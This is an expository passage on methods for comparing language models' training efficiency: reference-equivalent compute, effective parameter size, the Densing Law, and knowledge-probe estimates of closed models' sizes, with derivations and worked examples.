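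Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that using the same procedure for every dataset can still favour some of them. The tokenizer may suit some kinds of text better than others, and the settings, which they chose on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, may favour datasets that resemble those two. They decided against tuning separately for each dataset because differences in tuning effort would have distorted the comparison. The curves therefore show how each dataset performs under this procedure, and some datasets might do better under another.

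A purpose-trained reference works best for small models. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B averages 0.66 with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The open-sci-ref model trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ averages 0.67 with about an eleventh of that compute. With this family as the reference, SmolLM2's compute multiplier is at most about 0.09. Part of the gap must come from SmolLM2's 11 trillion training tokens, far more than is compute-efficient for such a small model. Nezhurina and colleagues offer the comparison only as a rough guide, since SmolLM2 also differs in its data, tokenizer and architecture.

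### Steep lines and weak small models

When a family has only two sizes, a weak small model makes the slope look steep. Nezhurina and colleagues illustrate this with EuroLLM. The 1.7B model took 13 times as much compute as the FineWeb-Edu model trained on 300 billion tokens, yet it scores 0.52 and the FineWeb-Edu model scores 0.57. The line from this model to a larger EuroLLM model rises steeply, but some of that steepness may reflect the small model's low score rather than an unusually large benefit from scale in the EuroLLM recipe.

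EuroLLM-1.7B may be weak on these tests because they are mostly in English and it spent much of its training on other languages, but the comparison does not establish this. The cause hardly matters for a reference curve, because the line is too steep either way. Adding models of intermediate size would reveal the problem, as would comparing the smallest model with an independent baseline of similar compute.

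### Deriving the equivalent

Ruan and colleagues begin with the summary scores S_m that a principal component analysis gives model m. They use three of them, and assume that within a family f each rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S_m = θ_f log C_m + ν_f

Both θ_f and ν_f are lists of three numbers. The first gives the rate at which each summary score rises, and the second gives its level when log C is zero. The capability score for a particular task is again the weighted sum of the summary scores, here in shorter notation:

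P_m = β·S_m + α

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

P_m = (β·θ_f) log C_m + (β·ν_f + α) = w_f log C_m + b_f

This is the reference curve, with slope w_f and intercept b_f. Ruan and colleagues fit w_f and b_f directly with an ordinary regression of P on log C over the reference family's models, so θ_f and ν_f don't need to be estimated separately.

For a model from another family, the question is which compute C̄ would put a reference model at the same score. Setting w_f log C̄ + b_f equal to P_m and solving gives:

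log C̄ = (P_m − b_f) / w_f

Model m's training compute is used only to calculate the multiplier, whose logarithm is log C̄ − log C_m. On a plot of capability score against log compute, this difference is the horizontal distance from the model to the reference curve.

The direction of the regression makes a small difference. Ruan and colleagues predict the score from compute and then invert the line to get the equivalent compute. Predicting compute directly from the score gives the same line only if the points lie exactly on a straight line. At R² = 0.9, it gives a line about 11% steeper. Predicting the score is the better choice because least squares assumes that the errors are in the predicted quantity, and a family's compute is usually known more precisely than its ability.

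### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented, but the compute figures are those of the real Llama-2 models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ C | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 22.92 | −0.60 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.56 × 10²³ | 23.19 | −0.20 |
| Llama-2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 23.92 | 0.90 |

Compute rises tenfold from the 7B model to the 70B model, and the score rises by 1.5. The 13B model falls almost exactly on the line between them, so the regression also gives a slope of 1.5 per factor of ten. The intercept, about −34.99, has no practical meaning because it is the line's predicted score for a model trained with a single operation.

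Suppose a model from another developer scores 0.45. Its equivalent is:

log₁₀ C̄ = (0.45 + 34.99) / 1.5 ≈ 23.63, so C̄ ≈ 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A quicker calculation starts from Llama-2 7B, which used 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The new model scores 1.05 higher, and the reference family's score rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in compute. The equivalent is therefore 10^(1.05/1.5) = 10^0.7, or about 5, times Llama-2 7B's compute, which again gives 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

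If the developer trained this model with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, its compute multiplier is 4.2 / 1.05 = 4. Meta's recipe would have needed four times the compute to reach the same score.

In the same example, a lower score for the smallest model would change the equivalent of a weak model more than that of a stronger one. If Llama-2 7B scored −0.80 instead of −0.60, the fitted slope would rise from 1.5 to about 1.66. The equivalent of the model scoring 0.45 would rise only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The equivalent of a model scoring −0.40, near the weak end, would rise by about 17%, from 1.1 to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

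### One model, several equivalents

The weights β are specific to the target task, so the model's score and the reference curve both change from task to task, and the equivalent normally does too.

A model has the same equivalent for every task if a single amount of Llama-2 compute would reproduce all three of its summary scores. That amount is the equivalent whatever weights a task gives the scores. The equivalent differs between tasks only when the model's mix of strengths is unlike that of any Llama-2 model.

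Phi-2 has such a mix. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas as a record of their predictions, so anyone can put phi-2's benchmark results into them. The table shows what this gives for three tasks: two-digit multiplication, and the GSM8K school maths problems with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Target task | Slope of the Llama-2 curve | Phi-2's capability score | Equivalent (FLOP) | Multiplier |
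|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 0.94 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 12 |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 1.09 | −1.74 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 27 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 2.04 | 0.81 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 56 |

The same formulas return the actual compute of Llama-2 7B and 70B to within 10%, so the spread does not come from a poor fit to the reference family. Phi-2 is equivalent to a model well below Llama-2 70B on one task and above it on another. (The highest figure lies beyond the largest Llama-2 model, so it relies on extending the line.)

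Much of the spread comes from a single benchmark, XWinograd, which tests language understanding outside English. Its weight is 6.80 in the multiplication formula, 0.13 in the formula for direct GSM8K answers and −2.39 in the one for chain of thought. Phi-2 gets only 53% on XWinograd, where guessing gives 50% and Llama-2 7B gets 75%. There is no obvious reason why a language test should help to predict multiplication. Benchmark results rise together across most of the models in the fit, so the regression can divide the weights among the benchmarks in many ways with similar accuracy. For a model that breaks this pattern, as phi-2 does, the particular weights matter a great deal.

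The slopes also depend on the task. Ruan and colleagues report capability scores as log-odds of success. A tenfold increase in Llama-2 compute raises this score by 5.5 on three-digit subtraction but by only about 1 on two collections of agent tasks. For agent tasks the reference is Llama-2-Chat, the post-trained version. An equivalent should therefore come with the name of its target task or a note that it uses the general score.

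### How straight the line is

The derivation assumes a straight line within the reference family. The main evidence for this is that Ruan and colleagues found that a line explained more than 90% of the variation in the first summary score (R² above 0.9), even in families trained mainly on code or on many languages.

With only three models, this threshold is easy to pass. If Llama-2 7B scored 0 and 70B scored 1, a straight line between them, based on the models' actual compute, would put 13B at about 0.27. But R² stays above 0.9 for any 13B score from 0 to 0.55. Even at 0, where nearly doubling the compute from 7B to 13B brings no improvement, R² is 0.93. An R² above 0.9 for three such models shows that the score rises with compute overall, but it is only weak evidence that the score rises in a straight line.

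Families with more models are more informative. A straight line fits the MMLU results for the seven Qwen1.5 models in Ruan and colleagues' table with an R² of about 0.99 over a 180-fold range of compute. That supports a straight line much more strongly than Llama-2 can, even though the Qwen1.5 models differ in their number of training tokens. Individual models still deviate from the line, and the 1.8B model scores about 2 points below it. Because the family gains about 17 points for each tenfold increase in compute, reading that model's compute off the line would give a figure about 23% too low.

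This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Ruan and colleagues plotted only families with a controlled recipe and comparable compute figures, so the result does not cover other families. They also found that the correlation with compute weakens for the second and third summary scores. On three-digit subtraction, the third score has by far the largest weight, so a straight line there depends on the component with the weakest support. They did check the weighted sums directly for this kind of task and found an especially strong relation for Llama-2, but again with only three models.

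A line can also estimate scores well between the models in a family but fail for models larger or smaller than those. Ruan and colleagues tried to predict the scores of larger models from the compute of smaller ones in the same family. They typically needed at least five models, and even five did not guarantee accurate predictions. They tested Qwen1.5 on two non-arithmetic tasks and OPT on two arithmetic ones, and for each family the predictions were accurate on one task but not on the other.

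### Shape and training settings within one suite

Ruan and colleagues also assume that every model in a family turns compute into ability with the same efficiency, which they list as a limitation of their method. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues) provides data on how far models from one suite can depart from that assumption.

The Gemstones are 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, all trained on 350 billion tokens of the same dataset. Unlike in most suites, models of the same size differ in width and depth. A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token, and its depth is the number of layers that process this list in turn. The Gemstones' widths range from 256 to 3,072 and their depths from 3 to 80. Each of the larger sizes has three models, one with common proportions, one wide and one deep.

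At equal compute, the deeper models had lower loss and higher benchmark accuracy. For example, among three models with about a billion parameters each and 8, 18 and 36 layers, average accuracy rose with depth. So two models with the same data, the same number of parameters and about the same training compute can have different abilities. If the small members of a reference family were wide and the large ones deep, the curve would be too steep, because it would include the benefit of depth as well as that of compute.

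A model's shape also affects how its compute is measured on the horizontal axis. The 6ND rule is inaccurate for extremely wide or narrow models, so McLeish and colleagues wrote a more detailed function for counting operations. Deep models did better for a given number of operations, but wide models did better for a given number of hours of computer time, because the team's software could more easily spread their work over many processors.

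McLeish and colleagues then tested how much training settings and the choice of checkpoints change a fitted scaling law. They assumed that the best number of parameters is proportional to compute raised to some exponent, and they estimated the exponent with two methods. The frontier method fits a line through the models with the lowest loss for their compute. The formula method fits an equation for the loss in terms of parameters and tokens, and derives the exponent from it.

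| Data used in the fit | Exponent, frontier method | Exponent, formula method |
|---|---|---|
| All checkpoints from the main runs | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Only the first 100 billion tokens | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Only after 120 billion tokens | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Checkpoints after a cooldown | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A cooldown is a final phase of training in which the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to the parameters, falls to zero. With the frontier method, restricting the data to late checkpoints raises the exponent from 0.46 to 0.80. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the recommended model becomes 8 times as large under the first exponent and 40 times as large under the second. The formula method is steadier, though the two methods give considerably different results even on the full data.

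Having five models does not prevent this. McLeish and colleagues picked five Gemstones that resembled models from the Chinchilla study in size and shape, and refitted both sets of data with the formula method. The Gemstones exponent fell from 0.70 to 0.63, and the Chinchilla exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61.

These exponents describe the best model size for a given amount of compute, so they can't be converted into errors in the slope of a reference curve. The Gemstones also vary in shape far more than a commercial family does. McLeish and colleagues plotted the width and depth of released models, including several from Llama and Google's Gemma, and most lie close to one line. So shape is probably a minor problem when Llama-2 is the reference.

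Mixing finished models with checkpoints saved before the cooldown would bend the reference curve, and the equivalents would then depend on which checkpoints went into the fit. The cooldown usually improves a model noticeably, so a checkpoint saved before it will tend to score lower than a finished model with the same compute. This problem can arise when someone with only three or four finished models adds checkpoints, which suites such as open-sci-ref make available, to get more points for the curve.

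## Stating the equivalent as model size instead of compute

A reference curve can plot score against number of parameters instead of compute. The curve then gives a model's effective parameter size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score.

A Llama-2 equivalent can be stated as either compute or model size, because Meta trained every size on 2 trillion tokens. The invented model in the earlier worked example had a reference-equivalent compute of 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 2 trillion gives an effective size of 35 billion parameters.

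The ratio of the model's effective size to its actual size differs from its compute multiplier. The model took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so its compute multiplier was 4. If it has 7 billion parameters and learned from 2.5 trillion tokens, its effective size is 5 times its actual size. If it has 3.5 billion parameters and learned from 5 trillion tokens, the training compute is the same, but its effective size is 10 times its actual size. Extra training text uses compute but adds no parameters, so a developer can raise the size ratio by training a small model for longer.

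Size is still the better unit for some questions. Running a dense model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token and enough memory to hold the parameters, so anyone who wants to put a model on a phone cares about N and very little about training compute. Size also matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so "a 100-billion-parameter model" can mean one with 100 billion parameters in total or one that uses 100 billion per token. For closed models, whose developers publish neither size nor training compute, an effective size can serve as a rough estimate of the real size.

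### Dense equivalents of routed models

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022) derives an effective size for mixture-of-experts models, which it calls routed networks. In the paper's models, every second feedforward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately) has E versions, called experts. A router, usually a small network, picks one expert for each token. Each token passes through N of the model's P parameters, so the model needs about as many operations per token as a dense model with N parameters, but it has to store all P.

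The team, at DeepMind and Google Research, trained 168 models, including dense ones, with up to 512 experts and three ways of choosing the expert. They fitted this law to the loss L:

log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N · log Ê + d

Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit of adding experts levels off at very high numbers. The constants a and b are negative, so loss falls with more parameters per token and with more experts. The constant c is positive, so adding experts helps less as N grows.

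The effective size N̄ is the size of the dense model with the same loss. A dense model has one expert, so N̄ solves L(N̄, 1) = L(N, E). Writing E₁ for the value of Ê at one expert, the solution is:

log N̄ = [(a + c log Ê) log N + b log(Ê / E₁)] / (a + c log E₁)

In one of their examples, a model with N = 5 million and 128 experts performs like a dense model with 55 million parameters, a gain of 11 times. The gain shrinks quickly for bigger models. With the constants fitted to their best routing technique, a model with N = 1.3 billion and 128 experts performs like a dense model with about 4.6 billion parameters, a gain of about 3.6 times. The formula gives no gain at N = 937 billion, or at about 85 billion for the other two techniques. These limits are long extrapolations, since even the largest model in the study had only about 200 billion parameters, including all its experts.

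Clark and colleagues stress that the numbers are valid only for models trained on 130 billion tokens. They trained every model on that amount, whatever its size, and the law has no term for the amount of data. A model with N = 15 million got almost 9,000 tokens per parameter and one with N = 870 million got about 150, so the small models were much closer to the best loss they could reach. Experts may therefore help large models less partly because those models had too little training. The team expects the 937-billion limit to rise with more tokens. They have evidence that the general analysis, but not the fitted values, holds at other token counts. Current models train on trillions of tokens, so putting their N and E into this formula would be a mistake.

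Within its range, though, this is about as reliable as an equivalent gets, because one laboratory trained all the models on the same data and measured their loss on the same kind of text. When Clark and colleagues plotted loss against N̄, dense and routed models fell on a single line over four orders of magnitude.

### Effective size across developers

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to models from any developer. The team, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, also develops the MiniCPM series of small models. They compare models on benchmarks rather than on loss, so they need a curve from size to benchmark score, which they build in two steps.

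The first step goes from size and data to loss. They trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter, using the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B. They then fitted:

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

The constants are unrelated to those of Clark and colleagues. L is the loss on the answer to a benchmark question, given the question, rather than the loss on ordinary text. A bare answer such as "C" gives a very noisy loss, so GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning for every question, and L covers the reasoning and the answer together.

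The second step goes from loss to score. The reference models are too small for this, as most of them do no better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues instead used finished MiniCPM-3 models and their checkpoints, from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − L₀))) + d

Here L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and γ is negative because the score falls as the loss rises. The curve fitted to models below 4 billion parameters predicted the scores of two much larger models well.

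To place another developer's model, they run both steps backwards. Its score S gives an inferred loss L̂, and the inferred loss gives an effective size N̂:

L̂ = L₀ − (1/γ) ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b·D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

The same loss can come from a small model trained on a lot of data or a large one trained on less, so stating the equivalent as a model size requires fixing the amount of data. "Densing Law of LLMs" fixes it at D₀ = 1 trillion tokens. The density of a model is its effective size divided by its actual size, N̂/N. MiniCPM-3-4B has a density of about 3, so it performs like a reference model with about 12 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens.

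Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models on five benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard, the MATH collection of competition problems, and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Llama-1, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1. By 2024, Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B had reached 3. The highest density so far followed:

ln ρ_max = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since the release of Llama-1. The fitted A is about 0.0073, so the highest density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days, a trend called the Densing Law. If this law holds, a developer could match today's best model with half the parameters in about three months, and with a fourteenth in a year. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B fits this trend well, since it came out four months after Mistral-7B and roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters.

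The team's own follow-up, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, supports the result. It covers 51 open models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's summary, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

Density measures value per parameter, so it is a poor guide to which model is best. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models at the time but not among the densest. Shrinking a large model by pruning (removing parts of it) or distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) usually lowered density. Of the compressed models Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. They suspect that developers did not train the others long enough after compressing them.

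### How far the density figures can be trusted

The largest reference model has only 0.8 billion parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens, while the formula estimates how a reference model would perform after training on 1 trillion. An effective size of 12 billion parameters at 1 trillion tokens corresponds to about 290 times the compute of the largest reference run. By comparison, the Llama-2 curve covers only a factor of ten. The second step is based on larger models, but it only relates loss to score and doesn't test whether the reference recipe would reach a given loss at 12 billion parameters.

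The formula also gives no effective size when the inferred loss of another developer's model is at or below b·D₀^(−β). The term a·N^(−α) shrinks towards zero as N grows but never reaches it, so every reference model trained on D₀ tokens has a loss above that floor. Another developer's model could easily reach the floor in practice, since Llama-3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and D₀ is only 1 trillion.

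The effective size becomes very sensitive to the score well before that point. The table shows this with invented constants (α is 1/3, and a is set so that the first entry is 1 billion). The last column assumes a larger D₀, which lowers the floor.

| Inferred loss | Effective size, floor at 0.40 | Effective size, floor at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 billion | 0.5 billion |
| 0.60 | 8 billion | 2.4 billion |
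| 0.50 | 64 billion | 8 billion |
| 0.40 | none | 64 billion |

In the middle column, reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.60 multiplies the effective size by 8, and a further reduction half as large, to 0.50, multiplies it by 8 again. The choice of D₀ also changes the growth rate. If two models have the same actual size, and the older one has a loss of 0.80 and the newer one a loss of 0.50, density doubled six times between them with the higher floor. With the lower floor, it doubled only four times, so the doubling time would be 1.5 times as long. Xiao and colleagues say that the growth rate depends on the reference models and benchmarks, but they report results for only one value of D₀. It would be good to know how much their 95-day doubling time would change with another value.

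Another concern is that the fit uses only the record-holders. A series of records can never fall, so the R² of 0.91 is less impressive than it would be for a trend through all 29 models.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by the LessWrong writers Sturb and LawrenceC, raises the more basic objection that the trend could simply be the result of developers training small models with more and more compute. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on more than ten times as many, and Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute much of the growth in density to larger and better training sets. A compute multiplier would include the extra tokens in its denominator, but the size ratio leaves them out. The Densing Law is therefore evidence that a given ability takes less and less compute to run, but it can't show that training recipes have improved at the same rate.

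Prices support the claim about running costs, but only loosely, because profit margins can also change. Xiao and colleagues found that a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 or better cost $20 in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024. They estimate that the price halved every 2.6 months, somewhat faster than density doubled, and they credit the difference to better software for running models.

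### Obscure facts at a fixed size

In all five benchmarks behind the Densing Law, a model can solve a large share of the questions by reasoning or by applying a method it has learned. In April 2026, Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, designed a test called Incompressible Knowledge Probes that leaves as little room for this as possible. Its 1,400 factual questions are in seven tiers, from the capital of Norway to the research field of little-known computer scientists. A model can know such a fact only if it stored it during training, and there is a limit to how much a parameter can store. Sturb and LawrenceC cite estimates between 1.4 and 3.6 bits per parameter.

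If effective size doubled every 3.5 months on this test as well, newer models should know more than older ones of the same size. Li's revised analysis checks this with 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

Accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1, and β₁ is about 0.15. Doubling the effective size adds 0.30 to its logarithm, so a doubling every 3.5 months should raise accuracy by 0.15 × 0.30 / 3.5, or about 0.0129 a month. The fitted β₂ is 0.0013 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the upper end of the interval would correspond to a doubling time of about 14 months.

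This is the most solid result of the test. In the first version of the analysis, which covered 96 models, the trend was −0.0010 a month. Sturb and LawrenceC tried hard to overturn this result. They gave each developer, and then each model family, its own baseline. They removed the variants that reason at length before answering, and the open models that Li had used to sort the questions into tiers. They also changed the scoring. The trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero each time.

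The remaining mismatch is that the Densing Law describes the densest model at each date, while Li's regression describes the average one. The average could lag if the best models had improved faster than the rest. But the same kind of regression finds large gains on other tests, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain much. The table gives Li's results for scores that developers published for open-weight models, with the new test in the first row.

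| Test | Models | Variation explained by log size | Monthly gain at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 91% | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 69% | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 52% | 1.99 |

Results on the two tests of pure recall barely change, while results on GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions, which demand the most reasoning, change fastest. The SimpleQA row uses only ten models, so conclusions about factual recall have to depend mostly on the first row.

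None of this refutes the Densing Law. As Sturb and LawrenceC point out, Xiao and colleagues never meant it to cover the recall of rare facts.

### Guessing the size of closed models

Estimating a model's unknown size requires a score that depends on size but hardly on release date. The usual alternative is to infer size from the model's price and speed. Li considers such estimates unreliable by more than a factor of two, because developers can change their margins, compress the parameters or serve many users at once.

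Li fits a straight line to the accuracy of 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

accuracy = α log₁₀ N + β, so N̂ = 10^((accuracy − β) / α)

This is the reference-curve method with parameters on the horizontal axis, except that the reference is a mixture of many families. Differences between the families' recipes show up as scatter around the line. To measure that scatter, Li left out one model at a time and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third to about three times the estimate.

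For mixture-of-experts models, Li uses the total number of parameters, which explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for the number active on each token. That fits the idea that facts are spread over all the experts. However, these percentages exaggerate the difference between the two measures. Sturb and LawrenceC note that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers the share of variation that active parameters can explain. In the first version, using active parameters instead of total parameters increased the typical error by only about 13%.

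The estimates for closed models are much less certain than the interval suggests. The first version estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that circulated widely. Sturb and LawrenceC found two faults behind it. About 9% of the questions, mostly in the hard tiers, were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys. The code also raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Wrong answers cost points and small models guess more often, so raising negative scores mainly helped small models and flattened the line. Ten extra points of accuracy then multiplied the estimated size by almost 5, compared with a little over 2 without that change.

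With both faults corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC offer this figure to show that the method is fragile, not as a better estimate. Li agreed in a reply that giving any single figure would not be honest and that the test can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. He added that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days. His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

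A good fit to the open models did not prevent this. Li wrote that he chose his settings with the aim of a high R² on the open models, and his first version reached 0.917. Halving the penalty for wrong answers would have given 0.920. Sturb and LawrenceC got 0.925 with a quarter of the original penalty, but the resulting sizes for the closed models seemed quite low to them. Scoring rules that agree closely on models of known size can give estimates that differ several-fold for larger models, and only two or three of the open models have a trillion parameters or more.

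A model's estimate also depends on how often it declines to answer. Li scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and the estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. The later version declines to answer far more often, and Anthropic probably did not shrink the model by a factor of five. For models that often decline, the estimate is a lower bound on what they know and a poor guide to their size.

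Like reference-equivalent compute, effective size depends on the test. On the five benchmarks used by Xiao and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model with a density of 3 has an effective size of 12 billion parameters. On questions about obscure hills and minor scientists, it will probably do about as well as any other 4-billion-parameter model. For choosing a cheaper model to run, effective size is most useful when measured on tests close to the intended work. Those tests are unsuitable for estimating a closed model's actual size, because better data and longer training raise the scores without adding parameters.

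## When families gain ability from compute at different rates

A compute multiplier comes from a single model, but people often want to apply it to a whole training recipe, as in "this recipe is four times as efficient as Meta's". That is valid only if the recipe's family gains ability from compute at the same rate as the reference family. Otherwise the multiplier changes with scale.

### The slope condition

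Suppose the reference family f and another family g each have their own straight line:

P = w_f log C + b_f

P = w_g log C + b_g

A model from family g with training compute C has the score w_g log C + b_g. Reading that score off the reference curve gives its equivalent compute:

log C̄ = (w_g log C + b_g − b_f) / w_f

The multiplier M is C̄ / C. Subtracting log C from both sides and undoing the logarithm (to base 10) gives:

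M = 10^((b_g − b_f)/w_f) · C^(w_g/w_f − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent of C is zero and M is the same at every compute level. If the slopes differ, M varies as a power of C, so any single value of M holds at only one compute level.

Small differences in slope matter because training compute varies so much. If family g's slope is 20% steeper than the reference family's, the exponent is 0.2, so the multiplier grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6, with each tenfold increase in compute. Over three tenfold increases, it grows about fourfold. The table applies this to the invented model from the earlier worked example, which had a multiplier of 4 at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP.

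| Training compute (FLOP) | Same slope | 20% steeper | 20% shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10²² | 4 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.05 × 10²³ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.05 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.05 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 10 | 1.6 |

Lines with different slopes also cross. With the steeper slope, they cross at about 10²⁰ FLOP, and below that Meta's recipe would be more efficient.

None of this affects the equivalent compute of an individual model.

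Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 show how large the effect can be. In the data of Ruan and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute raises MMLU accuracy by about 26 points for Llama-2 and 17 for Qwen1.5. The slope ratio is therefore 0.65, so Qwen1.5's multiplier should fall by more than half with each tenfold increase. Using the Llama-2 line, the multiplier is about 8 for the smallest Qwen1.5 model and about 1.2 for the largest, though both figures are rough because the two models score slightly outside the Llama-2 range. The slope ratio is still about 0.68 after allowing for guessing and converting the accuracies to log-odds, so the flat ends of the accuracy scale don't explain the difference.

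### What survives a change of reference family

When models are scored on the same capability measure, a model with a higher score always has a higher equivalent compute, because every usable reference curve rises with compute.

The ratio between two models' equivalent compute changes with the reference family. If the models' scores differ by ΔP, their equivalents in family f differ by a factor of 10^(ΔP/w_f). Switching the reference family from f to h raises that factor to the power w_f/w_h.

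Ho and colleagues fitted a slope, k, for each of three Llama families on their stitched capability scale. The slope is the rise in capability when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. Their fits gave k = 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1. A tenfold gap in compute in LLaMA 3.1 units is therefore a gap of 10^(0.12/0.20), or about fourfold, in LLaMA 2 units.

The compute ratios for the two families diverge much more when the gap in ability is larger. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on the same scale, which corresponds to 190 times the compute in LLaMA 2 and 6,300 times in LLaMA 3.1. Saying that one model has "200 times the compute" of another therefore means little unless the reference family is named.

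The choice of reference family can even change which model has the higher compute multiplier. Suppose model A scores 0.5 higher than model B and took 30 times as much compute to train. In LLaMA 2 units, A's equivalent compute is 12 times B's, so A has the lower multiplier and looks less efficient. In LLaMA 3.1 units, it is 64 times B's, so A looks more efficient.

### How the slope changes estimates of progress

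Ho and colleagues use these slopes to estimate how quickly training recipes improve. They write a model's capability as k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b represents the quality of its recipe. They take k from one family, calculate b for every model, and measure how fast b rises among the most capable models at each date. They leave out distilled models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

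| Family that supplies the slope | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |
| Average slope | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |

The published figures are rounded, so the middle columns don't exactly reproduce the last one. Across the three families, the estimates range from 1× (no improvement) to 50× a year.

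The range is so wide because this efficiency gain is the yearly growth of the frontier's compute multiplier, and the equivalent compute in that multiplier depends exponentially on 1/k. Suppose capability rises by 0.55 a year, the trend that Ho and colleagues found, while actual training compute grows fourfold. In LLaMA 2 units, equivalent compute grows by exp(0.55/0.20), or about 16-fold, and dividing by the fourfold growth in actual compute gives an efficiency gain of about fourfold. In LLaMA 3.1 units, equivalent compute grows about 98-fold for the same models and scores, so the efficiency gain is about 24-fold.

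Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result because it implies much faster progress than earlier studies found. They don't know why the slope is so low. Distillation of the smaller models could have caused it, but as far as they know, Meta didn't distil them. A single unusual model could also have shifted the slope considerably, since each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues kept the family because they had no strong reason to exclude it.

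Ho and colleagues tried two ways around the problem. The first was to fit one line through all models with known compute, from every family. This gave k = 0.22 and a gain of 2.7× a year, but the slope is probably too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the fit attributes some of the gain from better recipes to compute. The second was to look for later models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, which requires no slope. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, and they consider this method quite unreliable. An estimate of around 6× a year is plausible, but the data are also consistent with half or twice that rate.

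All these estimates also assume that better recipes raise b without changing k. If some recipes raise k, the efficiency gain is larger at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. Ho and colleagues had too few models to test this assumption.

### An architecture with a steeper slope

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested it with controlled experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025. They compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. They trained three kinds of model:

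- a single-layer LSTM of the kind researchers used before the transformer appeared in 2017
- a "retro" transformer, with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form
- a modern transformer.

The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. All of them used the same web text and tokenizer, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design. For each one, they then fitted a power law to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute:

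L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

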